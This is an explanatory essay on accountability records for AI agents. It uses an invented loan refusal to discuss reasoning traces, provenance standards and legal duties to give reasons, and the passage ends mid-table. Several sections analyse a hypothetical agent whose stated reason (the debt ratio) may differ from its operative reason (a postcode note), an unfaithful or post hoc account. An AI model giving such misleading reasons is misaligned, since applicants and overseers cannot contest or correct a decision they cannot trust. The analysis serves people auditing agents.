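# Accountability records that capture reasons as well as actions

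## What does a record of reasons add to a record of actions?

An organisation keeps an accountability record so that someone can later examine a decision and make somebody answer for it. For automated systems, this is usually an *action log*, which lists what the system did, when, with which inputs and under which identity. A record of reasons also contains a *stated reason*, the reason that a person or system gives for the action. Officials have long written down their reasons because the law requires it. With software, the question of recording reasons came up less often until companies began to hand decisions to AI agents.

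An *AI agent* is a program built around a language model that can act as well as write. The model calls tools, such as a database query or an email service, reads the results and chooses the next step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments. Before acting, the model often generates text in which it works through the problem. This text is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. It looks like a record of reasons, and some people want organisations to keep it as one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces alongside inputs and tool calls, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions.

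### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that lets an AI agent decide on small loans. The lending policy caps an applicant's debt payments at 40% of income. The policy reaches the agent as text, so no line of code forces the model to apply the cap in the same way every time. One morning the agent handles application A-1047 and leaves this action log:

| Time | Action | Input or result |
|---|---|---|
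| 10:02:11 | Read application | Income of 3,000 a month |
| 10:02:14 | Read bank statements | Six months; deposits match the stated income |
| 10:02:19 | Read credit file | Debt payments of 1,290 a month |
| 10:02:23 | Search internal notes | One note: arrears in the applicant's postcode run above average |
| 10:02:26 | Read lending policy | Version 7; cap of 40% |
| 10:02:31 | Calculate ratio | 1,290 / 3,000 = 43% |
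| 10:02:38 | Send decision | Refused |

Each entry also records the agent's version, the account it ran under and an identifier that links the entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs similar sample entries for an agent that sends email. They record the tool, its arguments, the user behind the request and the time.

As logs go, this is a good one. A reader still cannot tell from it:

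- whether the agent refused because of the ratio, the postcode note or both;
- whether it would have refused if the search had returned nothing;
- whether the model was already heading for a refusal when it calculated the ratio;
- whether it considered offering a smaller loan;
- whether 40% is a defensible place to draw the line.

Most of this list would be easy to work through with conventional software. If a program contains the instruction "refuse if the ratio exceeds 0.40", anyone with the code and the inputs can read the reason for a refusal. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, gives the contrasting example of a customer-service agent that refuses a refund. The trace contains the order history, the return window, the policy text and the refusal, but the company still cannot tell the customer why those inputs led to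 a refusal. The post is an opinion piece without measurements, but its description fits the loan log exactly.

Nian and colleagues list five questions that an agent's auditor must answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list does not include why the agent acted. They consider a sixth question but conclude that any candidate would either reduce to the existing five or be a constraint on how to design the audit.

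The loan case casts some doubt on that conclusion. Suppose the auditor wants to check the rule "refuse when debt payments exceed 40% of income". The log holds the ratio and the outcome, which show that the agent complied. But if the rule is "the applicant's postcode must play no part in the decision", the log is not enough, because it shows that the agent retrieved the note but not whether the agent relied on it. Nian and colleagues prove the modest result that if a record lacks a field that a rule needs, nobody can determine compliance from the record, however many other events it contains. Their proof covers rules that a machine can check. A ban on relying on a postcode is looser, but the same logic applies. They also acknowledge that a trace holds what each step did and "not what it relied on".

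A record of reasons adds a field for what the actor relied on. Designers often ask for such a field and then leave it out. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, calls for audit trails that capture why an agent acted as well as what happened, and lists "record reasoning chain" among the tasks. The sample code for that pattern stores the time, the session, the function name, the phase of the action and details of any error, but not the reason.

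In the loan case, the agent fills in the reason field beside the log with "Refused because debt payments are 43% of income and the policy limit is 40%."

### Who has to answer, and for what

"Accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. This section mostly uses a narrow definition from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, which is the court, regulator, customer or superior to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

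Each part of Bovens's definition of accountability rules out some cases. An organisation that publishes its files is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. An actor free to give any account it likes, or none, is not accountable either. An actor that faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information, though the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get results, because a parliament or a minister acts on what they find.

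In the loan case the lender is the actor, and the applicant, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court could each be the forum. Bovens divides account-giving into three stages, in which the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. The action log serves the first stage well, but it lacks the reasons the applicant asks for in the second. By then it is late to start recording them. Cranefield and Oren note that an actor who may have to give an account must decide beforehand what information to preserve.

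They also ask what it would take for a software agent to give and demand accounts itself. Whether the agent could ever replace the lender as the actor is a separate dispute. For now, the agent only supplies the sentence the lender will use to defend itself.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Bovens's actor must "explain and justify", which are two different things. An *explanation* is an account of how a decision came about, while a *justification* is a reason offered to show that the decision was acceptable. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and illustrates it with loans. A breakdown of how much each input raised an applicant's risk score is an explanation. A lender gives a justification when it cites a debt-to-income ratio above 45% and the credit policy and regulation that forbid lending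 above that level.

A stated reason can also differ from the *operative reason*, the consideration that in fact moved the decision. The agent's sentence about the 43% ratio is a stated reason, and it justifies the refusal because the ratio exceeds the cap and the policy supports refusing on that basis. But at least three sequences of events could have produced that sentence. The agent may have calculated the ratio, compared it with the cap and refused. Or the postcode note may have inclined the model towards refusal, and the model then used the ratio to justify it. Or both may have contributed, with the note leading the agent to enforce a cap that it tends to relax for applicants from other areas. In the second case, the justification is as good as in the first, but it did not cause the refusal.

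*Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on auditing the rationales that AI models give, argues that the difference matters less to the forum than one might think. It applies Bovens to the model by treating it as a "proxy actor" for the purpose of auditing, without implying legal personhood. On this view, a forum judges the account it receives because it cannot observe the process behind it, and even a rationale composed after the fact shows which norms the model prioritizes.

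In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) also gives priority to justification, using credit scoring as an example. Górski observes that how people reach decisions is largely separate from how they justify them. Nobody expects a judge to disclose the neuron firing patterns behind a judgment. A list of model weights is about as useless to a refused borrower, who needs an argument from facts, law and contract that he or she can contest.

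That is right about weights, but a forum may still need the operative reason, as the 45% example shows. In the dialogue that Tajouri and colleagues construct, the applicant objects that a new permanent job has raised her income. The lender replies that it must hold every applicant to the same standard. This reply is both part of the justification and a factual claim about how the lender decides. If the agent in the loan case waives the cap for people from better postcodes, the claim is false and the justification fails. A justification that appeals to equal treatment therefore depends on an explanation of how the decision was made. Górski does not propose dropping explanations, and reads the legal right to an explanation as covering both explanations and justifications. The same paper warns that neutral-looking data can bring race or gender into a credit score by proxy, which is the usual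 worry about postcodes.

The operative reason is hard to identify. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which considers how US agencies might use AI, says that a model's reasons exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of activation inside the network that people cannot yet interpret. Those patterns may not contain a reason that could be stated in a sentence. The idea of an operative reason still has a practical meaning, because one can ask whether the agent would have refused without the note. The *faithfulness* of a stated reason or reasoning trace is how well it matches the operative reason, and experiments are needed to find out how often language models achieve it.

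### Four properties of a record

The lender's record can fail in ways other than being unfaithful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates four properties that are easy to confuse. The failures in the last column are variants of the loan case.

| Property | What it means | What can settle it | A failure in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the required fields and agrees with itself | Software | The field for the rule applied is empty |
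| Adequacy | The record is specific enough for a reader to understand, limit, repeat and challenge the decision | A reader | The reason field holds only "does not meet our criteria" |
| Fidelity | Everything in the record about the decision is true: evidence, rule, author, time and reason | Evidence from outside the record | The record gives the ratio as the reason, but the postcode note decided the matter |
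| Merits | The decision itself was right | A fresh look at the decision | The agent counted a debt of 180 a month that the credit file marks as repaid; the correct ratio is 37% |

Brandes calls a record *sufficient* when it is adequate and true, and derives ten questions that such a record must answer. The definition deliberately leaves out the merits of the decision. A truthful, specific record of a bad decision is valuable because it lets a stranger find the mistake. In the last row, for example, anyone who compares the calculation with the credit file will see that the debt was repaid.

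Two records that Brandes constructed show the limits of automatic checks. The first truthfully recorded a wrong decision about a change to a clinical-trial registry. The decision relied on a rule that applied only to changes made after enrolment had begun, but the dates in the record showed that this change came earlier. The record passed all four automatic checks, though a reader who reapplied the rule would catch the error. The second was a falsified record of how reviewers had settled a disputed label in a dataset. Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement and marked the decision as unanimous. This record also passed every check, and it read as specific and complete. No procedure that reads only the record could expose the change, because it must treat a true record and a false one of the same form alike. A log of the votes kept by someone else would have exposed it.

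The same is true of the loan record. Its fields are full, its arithmetic is correct and the applicant can understand it, but it would look the same if the postcode note had decided the application, which would make the record false.

An independent action log would help less here than it did with the votes. It could confirm that the agent retrieved the note, but it would not show how the note affected the decision. According to Zhao and colleagues, even with every record available, an audit of logs cannot establish legal responsibility or what a human approver intended and understood.

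The lender could draw on three traditions to address this. Provenance systems describe where an object came from and what happened to it. PROV, a general-purpose data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, could link the refusal to the credit file, the policy version and the note. Legal duties to give reasons are much older. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, US agencies must document the information they considered, the alternatives they weighed and the reasons for their choice, so that the public and the courts can examine them. Schemes for logging the reasons of AI agents are the newest and have mostly appeared in 2026. One of them, TRACE, has fields for a claim, the evidence for it, the warrant that connects the two and whatever would defeat it. Brandes reports that TRACE's designers concede their checks can test whether the fields are consistent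 but not whether they are true.

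## What can provenance systems say about why?

A *provenance record* lists the materials, steps and actors behind something. Art dealers keep them for paintings, and scientists keep them for data, so that others can judge how far to trust the result. Around 2006, researchers whose systems each stored provenance differently began to look for a common format. *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (Missier, 2016) describes the "provenance challenges" in which the researchers tested whether their systems could exchange records without losing information. That work led to PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard.

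W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which defines the PROV data model, uses "provenance" for everything involved in "producing, influencing, or delivering" a thing. A borrower who has been refused a loan wants to know what influenced the decision. PROV has many terms for influence, but most of them are about access.

### The PROV model

PROV describes the past with three types of thing. An *entity* is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a credit file as it stood on a particular morning. If the credit agency updates the file, the new version is a new entity. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, organisations and running software can all be agents in this sense, so the lender and its AI agent are both agents.

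Relations connect these things. The loan log has no entry for the act of deciding, so a PROV graph of the refusal needs one more activity, "decide", to represent the model call between the calculation at 10:02:31 and the sending of the refusal at 10:02:38.

| Relation | What it asserts | For application A-1047 |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | "Decide" used the application, bank statements, credit file, postcode note, policy and ratio |
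| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | "Decide" generated the refusal |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came about by transforming, updating or building on another | The 43% ratio derives from the application and the credit file |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity, optionally with a plan | The AI agent had the deciding role, with policy version 7 as its plan |
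| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The AI agent acted for the lender |

A reader working backwards from the refusal reaches "decide", then the six items it used, then the sources of the ratio. Another path leads from "decide" to the AI agent and then to the lender.

An ombudsman would also want the record to state whether the refusal derives from the postcode note, but the lender has no basis for saying either way. According to W3C, a chain of usage and generation is necessary for a derivation but not sufficient to establish one. If a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV provides no test for whether such a chain involves a derivation and leaves the matter to "unspecified means". The graph therefore proves that the agent read the note before refusing, but not that the refusal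 derives from either the note, which is the suspected reason, or the ratio, which is the stated one.

PROV also has a catch-all relation, wasInfluencedBy, which follows from any of the others. Because "decide" used the note, anyone may write that the note influenced "decide". W3C defines influence as the *capacity* to have an effect, so this statement adds nothing to the fact that the agent read the note and doesn't prove that the note affected the decision.

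Provenance is better at ruling causes out than at identifying them. Under W3C's definition of usage, an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If the agent had searched the notes only after sending the refusal, the note could not have caused the refusal. That inference holds only if the record is complete, which requires separate safeguards. It also would not rule out the postcode as a cause, since the applicant's address is probably on the application form.

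PROV's closest equivalent to a reason is the *plan*, a set of actions or steps that an agent intends to follow to reach a goal. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives recipes, instructions and workflows as examples. Naming policy version 7 as the plan shows a reader which rule the agent had to apply. But PROV puts no requirements on what a plan contains, so software that reads the graph can find the policy file without finding the 40% cap inside it. Missier notes that PROV deliberately omits the structure of the process behind a result, and that an extension called ProvONE adds it for scientific workflows. The steps in those workflows are fixed in advance, so comparing the plan with the run exposes any departure. A lending policy that a language model reads as text doesn't fix the steps in this way, so the reader still has to find out whether the model followed it.

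PROV records delegation in just as little detail. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record does not specify how much responsibility each one bears. PROV also does not certify that a record is true. The documentation of prov, a software library for such records, describes them as somebody's account of what happened and notes that two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. The standard does let an author put an account in a *bundle* and record who asserted it, so an ombudsman could at least distinguish the lender's account from the software vendor's.

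### Exact reasons in databases

In database queries, "why" can have an exact answer. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for an item in a query's result. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced the item's presence in the result, and *where-provenance* is the locations from which the query extracted it.

Suppose the lender also runs an ordinary query that lists every applicant with at least one missed payment. The tables hold four rows:

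| Row | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Applications | A-1050 |
| a2 | Applications | A-1051 |
| m1 | Missed payments | A-1050, credit card, March |
| m2 | Missed payments | A-1050, phone contract, June |

The query matches the two tables on the application number and returns A-1050. A set W of rows is a *witness* for an answer t to a query Q if running Q on those rows alone still returns t, that is, if t ∈ Q(W). The whole database is always a witness, so the useful witnesses are the minimal ones, which stop being witnesses if they lose any row. For A-1050, these are {a1, m1} and {a1, m2}. Row a2 appears in neither. Neither missed payment is necessary, because A-1050 stays on the list if the lender deletes only one of them.

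Databases have their own version of the postcode problem. *Default-all is dangerous!* (2011) compares two queries over one table. The first returns every row. The second returns every row that shares its first value with some row in the table, which is also every row, since each row matches itself. The results are identical, but the second query also pairs each row with any others that share its first value, and those other rows can then appear in the why-provenance. They do not appear in the minimal witnesses, which Buneman and colleagues showed are the same for all equivalent queries. A calculation can therefore eliminate a row that the database read but did not need, but nobody can do the same for the postcode note.

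Why-provenance is still in use. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, surveyed it alongside "how" provenance, which also tracks how the rows combine. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026) works with Datalog, a query language whose rules can build on their own results. It describes each set of facts in the why-provenance as a "real" reason for the answer, meaning the derivation uses every fact in the set.

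The provenance of a query's results is exact because, as Missier explains, the query's semantics define it. The query text is a complete account of how to get from the rows to the answer. He contrasts this with coarse-grained provenance, which lists only a function's inputs and outputs. A call to a language model normally gets the coarse kind, which records the prompt and the response.

This definition is hard to apply to an agent, where a witness would be a set of documents that suffices for a refusal. In the missed-payments query, extra rows can never remove A-1050 from the list, so a witness remains sufficient whatever else the tables hold. But an agent that would refuse on the credit file alone may approve once it also sees a letter about a new job. It may also decide differently on two runs with the same documents. Its decision depends partly on the wording of the prompt and the model's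 learned parameters, as well as on the documents. There is no query text from which to derive which input mattered, so anyone who wants to know has to run experiments on the model.

The lender could instead take the cap out of the prompt and write it as a query. The reason for a refusal under the cap would then be as exact as the reason for A-1050, but the lender would lose any judgement it wanted from the agent in borderline cases.

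### Following data across organisations

Much of what determines a loan decision happens before the lender's log begins. A credit agency compiled the credit file, and the postcode note may have come from an outside analytics firm. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording the whole *decision pipeline*, which consists of the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects, across all the organisations involved. They are more concerned about opaque connections between systems than about opaque algorithms. A faulty sensor can disrupt distant systems, and the disruption is hard to trace back because each operator sees only its own part.

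Suppose the analytics firm wrote the postcode note from ten-year-old data. The lender's log starts at 10:02:23, when the agent finds the note, but a decision-provenance record would trace the note back to the firm and its dataset. Singh and colleagues say this matters for liability, because identifying the system that caused a harm helps to identify the organisation that may be held responsible. The same record can also clear an organisation that acted properly.

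*Decision Provenance* also calls for software to act on provenance while a system is running, for example by filtering out data that has expired or come through an unreliable source. For the lender, this may be the most practical idea in the paper. If the lender tags area statistics as unfit for individual credit decisions and blocks them, it can show that the agent never received the note, so nobody needs to work out whether the note influenced the model. The paper argues for a research programme, though, and doesn't evaluate a working system. It describes its approach as a complement to research on the algorithms themselves, so the model's inner workings remain unexplained.

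Files can also carry their own provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a specification for *Content Credentials*. These are signed statements that travel with an image, video or document and can list the device or software that made it, later edits, and whether generative AI produced it. If an applicant sends the lender a photographed payslip with a valid credential, the lender learns that the holder of a certain signing certificate made those statements about the file, and that the file has not changed since. The credential does not establish that the statements are true or that the payslip is genuine, since a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a forgery. A missing credential means little, because many programs remove this data. Where a credential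 lists an edit, it shows that the signer reported the edit but not why anyone made it.

### Writing explanations from the record

A provenance graph is hard to read, and Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, stress that it is not an explanation. Their method generates explanations from the graph. A lawyer or other expert first writes a model sentence for each explanation the organisation must give. An engineer then works out what provenance the application must record, writes a query to find the relevant facts in the graph, and turns the sentence into a template to be filled with the query's results. A separate service runs alongside the application and produces the sentences on request.

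One of their two test scenarios, which they developed with a credit agency, is a refused credit card. In the model sentence, the applicant is told that an automated scoring system used the application and a credit score from a credit referencing agency. The same template can produce "your credit score" for the applicant and "the borrower's credit score" for the bank's support staff. Developing a sentence took as little as two hours. They simulated the decisions and used fictitious data because the partners could not share personal records.

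Huynh and colleagues chose not to let generative AI write the sentences because it can produce false statements, and a legally required explanation must not mislead. Templates solve that problem for the figures. A template for the loan case might read "We refused your application because your debt payments are [ratio] of your income and our limit is [cap]", and the query would correctly fill in 43% and 40%. But an engineer wrote the word "because" into the template before anyone applied for a loan. If a program enforces the cap, the stated reason is true of every refusal made under that rule. If an AI agent decides, the service will print the same sentence even when the postcode note decided the matter. The credit-card sentence is safer, since it claims only that the system took certain data into account.

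### Provenance for AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents built on language models. It records each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. When an agent's tool relies on such a call, PROV's wasInformedBy relation links the two. Programmers can capture most of this by adding a line above a tool's code and wrapping the model in a recording layer.

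The system was demonstrated on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. For each layer of metal, a physics model calculates the consequences of several control options, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad answer can spoil later layers, and the graph lets an engineer trace a defect back to the prompt and response where it began. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

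Souza and colleagues want the graph to show, among other things, which input data "led an agent to make a particular decision". It shows only which data the agent had, but this is still useful. For A-1047, a reader could see the exact wording of the postcode note and whether the prompt included an instruction to disregard it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, draws the distinction more strictly. It defines nine relations for agent records and compares each with PROV.

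| Relation | Compared with PROV | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Inherited | The software around the model supplied an item to a step |
| Generate | Inherited | A step produced an item |
| Derive | Inherited | One item's content is a transformation of another's |
| Depend-on | Strengthened | The step would have gone differently if the item had been absent or different |
| Trigger | Strengthened | Something caused a step to happen at all |
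| Invalidate | Strengthened | New evidence makes an item unusable as a basis, though the item stays on record |
| Update | Strengthened | A new version replaces an old one in the same place |
| Support | New | An item's content, taken as given, provides enough grounds for a claim or step |
| Contradict | New | The contents of two items cannot both hold |

The support and contradict relations are new because PROV never compares the contents of two items. A third party can judge support by reading both, whether or not the agent saw the evidence. The depend-on relation concerns what would have happened without a given input, so a step may use ten documents but depend on only one.

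These relations make the worry about the loan precise. In the bad case, the refusal depends on the postcode note, which does not support it, and not on the ratio, which does support it. PROV's vocabulary cannot express this, but Wang and colleagues' vocabulary can, provided that somebody has established the facts.

The record therefore includes how each link was established. The survey labels a link *instrumented* if the software logged it directly, *inferred* if a person or model judged it afterwards, and *declared* if the agent reported it. Use and generate links are always instrumented. Depend-on links are always inferred, from replays, from runs with an item removed or from tracking how information flows. A link that the lender takes from the agent's reason field or reasoning trace is only declared, and drawing it as an arrow in a graph does not strengthen the evidence for it. Wang and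 colleagues conclude that finer logging cannot reveal what a decision depended on, and advise developers to keep logs at the level of steps and put resources into the ability to replay a run and into careful human judgements of support.

Support is also hard to judge. Two reviewers may disagree about whether 43% is enough to warrant a refusal, because the answer depends on how much room the policy leaves for exceptions. The survey asks reviewers to fix a threshold in advance and report how often they agree. It leaves open whether to add two relations that matter for accountability, one linking an action to the policy that authorised it and one for responsibility when agents delegate to each other. None of the benchmarks in its catalogue tests a complete chain of provenance, although the survey built its corpus by following citations from fifteen starting works and may have missed some.

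### Checking the agent's sentence

An ombudsman can use a provenance graph to check each piece of evidence in the agent's stated reason. The credit file exists, the agent read it before deciding, and the ratio and the cap both match their sources. If the agent had invented a figure, applied an old policy or counted a repaid debt, the check would expose it.

The ombudsman can also list everything the agent had in front of it and cross off what the sentence mentions, which leaves the bank statements and the postcode note. The statements match the stated income, so they give no obvious ground for refusing. The note does suggest a ground, but one the lender would not want to defend. The list can be no more detailed than the record, so if the graph treats each document as a single entity, the list will miss the address on the application form, which the agent read together with the income. Even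 so, the ombudsman can now ask about the note in the lender's internal files, which the applicant could not have done without knowing it existed.

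## What must officials write down when they decide?

An ombudsman can ask the lender about the postcode note, but the answer is of little use if the lender can make it up after being asked. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in disputes with government bodies. Their rules mostly do not bind private lenders, so suppose for now that a US federal agency runs the loan scheme and its AI agent refused application A-1047. The refusal letter contains the agent's sentence about the 43% ratio. When the applicant sues, the agency's lawyers add that the applicant changed jobs twice last year. The court has to decide whether the agency can use the job changes to defend the refusal.

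### The agency's own reasons

Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, describes a 1935 case, *Pacific States Box & Basket v. White*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld an agency's action because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. The agency did not have to find any facts or explain its action.

The Court was stricter in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a company that owned water, gas and electricity suppliers had bought some of its preferred shares while the SEC, the US financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of $1.16 million in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on condition that the managers gave up these shares at cost plus 4% interest.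 It said it was applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

The Court found that earlier judgments contained no such ban. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The justices accepted that the SEC might have the power to adopt one, but they judged the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order.

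Courts are stricter about the reasons agencies give than about those given by Congress or lower courts. Stack (2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may uphold a judgment that rests on the wrong reasons. In *Chenery* the justices explained that an appeal court can settle a point of law itself, so sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the SEC the job of deciding what managers may do during a reorganisation, and a court that filled in the missing judgement would be taking over that job.

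*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) dealt with an agency that gave no reasons, a situation *Chenery* had not covered. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary did not explain why he thought there was none. After residents and conservation groups sued, the government defended the decision with sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Court rejected them as *post hoc rationalisations*, meaning reasons produced after a decision and presented as if they had guided it. It told the lower court to review the decision on the full record that the Secretary had before him at the time.

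The justices did not require formal written findings in that case, but if officials record no reasons when they decide, a court may call them to testify about their thinking. If they do record reasons, the challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before the court will do so. Writing reasons down therefore protects officials from questioning, whether or not the reasons are honest.

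*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) is the closest of these cases to the loan. A group wanted to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, and the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses such banks, refused in a brief letter. He reconsidered and refused again, writing that he could not reach "a favorable conclusion as to the need factor" and listing the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. An appeals court found the explanation too unclear to review and ordered a trial with new evidence.

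The Supreme Court disagreed about the remedy. It held that a judge should review the existing record and, if the explanation is inadequate, get a fuller one from the agency. But the Comptroller could not switch to a different reason. His letters were curt, but they showed that he had refused because the area did not need another bank. Courts had to judge the refusal on that finding.

### What the reasons must address

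*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the quality of an agency's reasons. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It then learned that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and that owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. Since the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, the agency scrapped it.

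The Court held that this was arbitrary. Doubts about seatbelts were a reason to stop accepting seatbelts, but the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must look at the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It will normally lose if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
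- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence;
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

If Congress had barred the loan agency from considering postcodes, relying on the note would be a fault of the first kind. But a court normally looks for such faults in the agency's explanation and record, and the agent's sentence does not mention the note. The other faults are easier to find. If the agent had counted a repaid debt, its explanation would contradict the credit file. If the policy allowed smaller loans and the agent never considered one, the court could ask why not, much as it asked about airbags.

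### Elaborating an old reason and supplying a new one

A central question in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) was whether the department had explained its original reason or replaced it. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) had protected from deportation some 700,000 people who came to the US as children, and had made them eligible to work. In a 2017 memorandum, Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended the programme on the ground that it was illegal. A court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to do better. Nine months after Duke's memorandum, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second one. She repeated that DACA was illegal, and added that its legality was at least doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration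 law.

The U.S. Supreme Court said the department could either elaborate on Duke's reasons or make a new decision, which could rest on any reasons but had to follow the procedures for new decisions. Nielsen had expressly left Duke's decision in place, so she was limited to Duke's reasons, and her policy arguments did not count because they were new. The Court treated even her argument that the programme's legality was in doubt as new, because an agency that believes a programme is illegal presumably has to act, whereas one that only has doubts may choose to do nothing.

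Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons was meant to stop lawyers inventing arguments in court, and that Nielsen was the official in charge. The majority replied that the problem "is the timing, not the speaker", and gave three grounds for the ban. People affected by a decision can respond to it properly only if they have the reasons in time. The public can be more confident that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit. Litigants and judges do not have to deal with reasons that keep changing.

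The same rule applies to the applicant's job changes. The loan agency may explain how the agent got from 1,290 and 3,000 to 43%, or where the 40% cap comes from. It may not defend the refusal by citing the job changes, because that would be a new reason. To rely on them, it would have to withdraw the refusal and decide the application again.

According to Pierce, the American duty is still in force. In a 2025 case, *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the duty to explain changes of position. But the duty may not apply to the president. In its modern form it rests mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which applies to agencies, and the Court does not count the president as one. Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that give the president power to act directly.

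### Duties in other legal systems

The European Union has a general duty to state reasons, which, as Brandes notes, appears in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The leading judgment is *Commission v. Sytraval* (1998). The European Commission had rejected a complaint by French security firms that the state was subsidising a competitor linked to the post office. The Court of Justice held that a statement of reasons must "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed by the institution", so that the people concerned can understand it and a court can review it. The detail required depends on the circumstances. The Court also treated a lack of adequate reasons as a fault in its own right, separate from whether the reasons were correct.

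English law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons for their decisions, though many statutes do, and judges sometimes hold that fairness requires it. In *R v. Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum time they would spend in prison. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that there was no general duty. But it held that these prisoners were entitled to the substance of the judges' advice to the Home Secretary, and to his reasons if he departed from it, partly because a prisoner who does not know the reasons cannot tell whether the decision contains an error that a court could correct.

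In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that fairness required written reasons for a decision as important as whether Mavis Baker could stay in the country. Baker, a Jamaican woman with four Canadian-born children, had asked to stay on compassionate grounds and was refused without reasons. When her lawyer asked for them, the government supplied the notes of the junior officer who had reviewed the file. The Court accepted the notes as the reasons but set the decision aside, partly because the notes were hostile to her as a single mother with several children and a psychiatric illness, and so gave a reasonable impression of bias.

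*Baker* shows how valuable a record can be when the official did not write it for the person the decision affects. A polished refusal letter would probably have left out the remarks that decided the case.

In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the same court made reasons the starting point for reviewing most administrative decisions. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian agents. The Court held that where reasons are required, the decision-maker must use them to justify the outcome to the person affected, and that a justifiable outcome alone is not enough.

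Australia also has no general common law duty to give reasons, but it has a general rule on what reasons must contain. Under section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, whenever another Act requires written reasons, the decision-maker must state its findings on the material facts and identify the evidence for them. The High Court interpreted similar wording in *Minister for Immigration v. Yusuf* (2001), a refugee case, and held that a tribunal must set out the findings it actually made but need not add others that a judge might think important. If the tribunal leaves a matter out, however, a court may infer that it did not consider the matter material.

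This inference is unreliable for the loan. The agent's sentence leaves out the postcode note, so a reader following *Yusuf* would conclude that the agent gave the note no weight. That conclusion is reasonable for a tribunal, whose members have a legal duty to list what they found important and can understand that duty. But a language model may leave out the note because refusal letters do not usually mention postcodes, even if the note was decisive.

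### Four rules for a record of reasons

These systems differ on when officials must give reasons, but their standards for an acceptable reason are largely the same. Those shared standards lead to four rules for designing a record.

| Rule | Where it is clearest | How the loan agency could break it |
|---|---|---|
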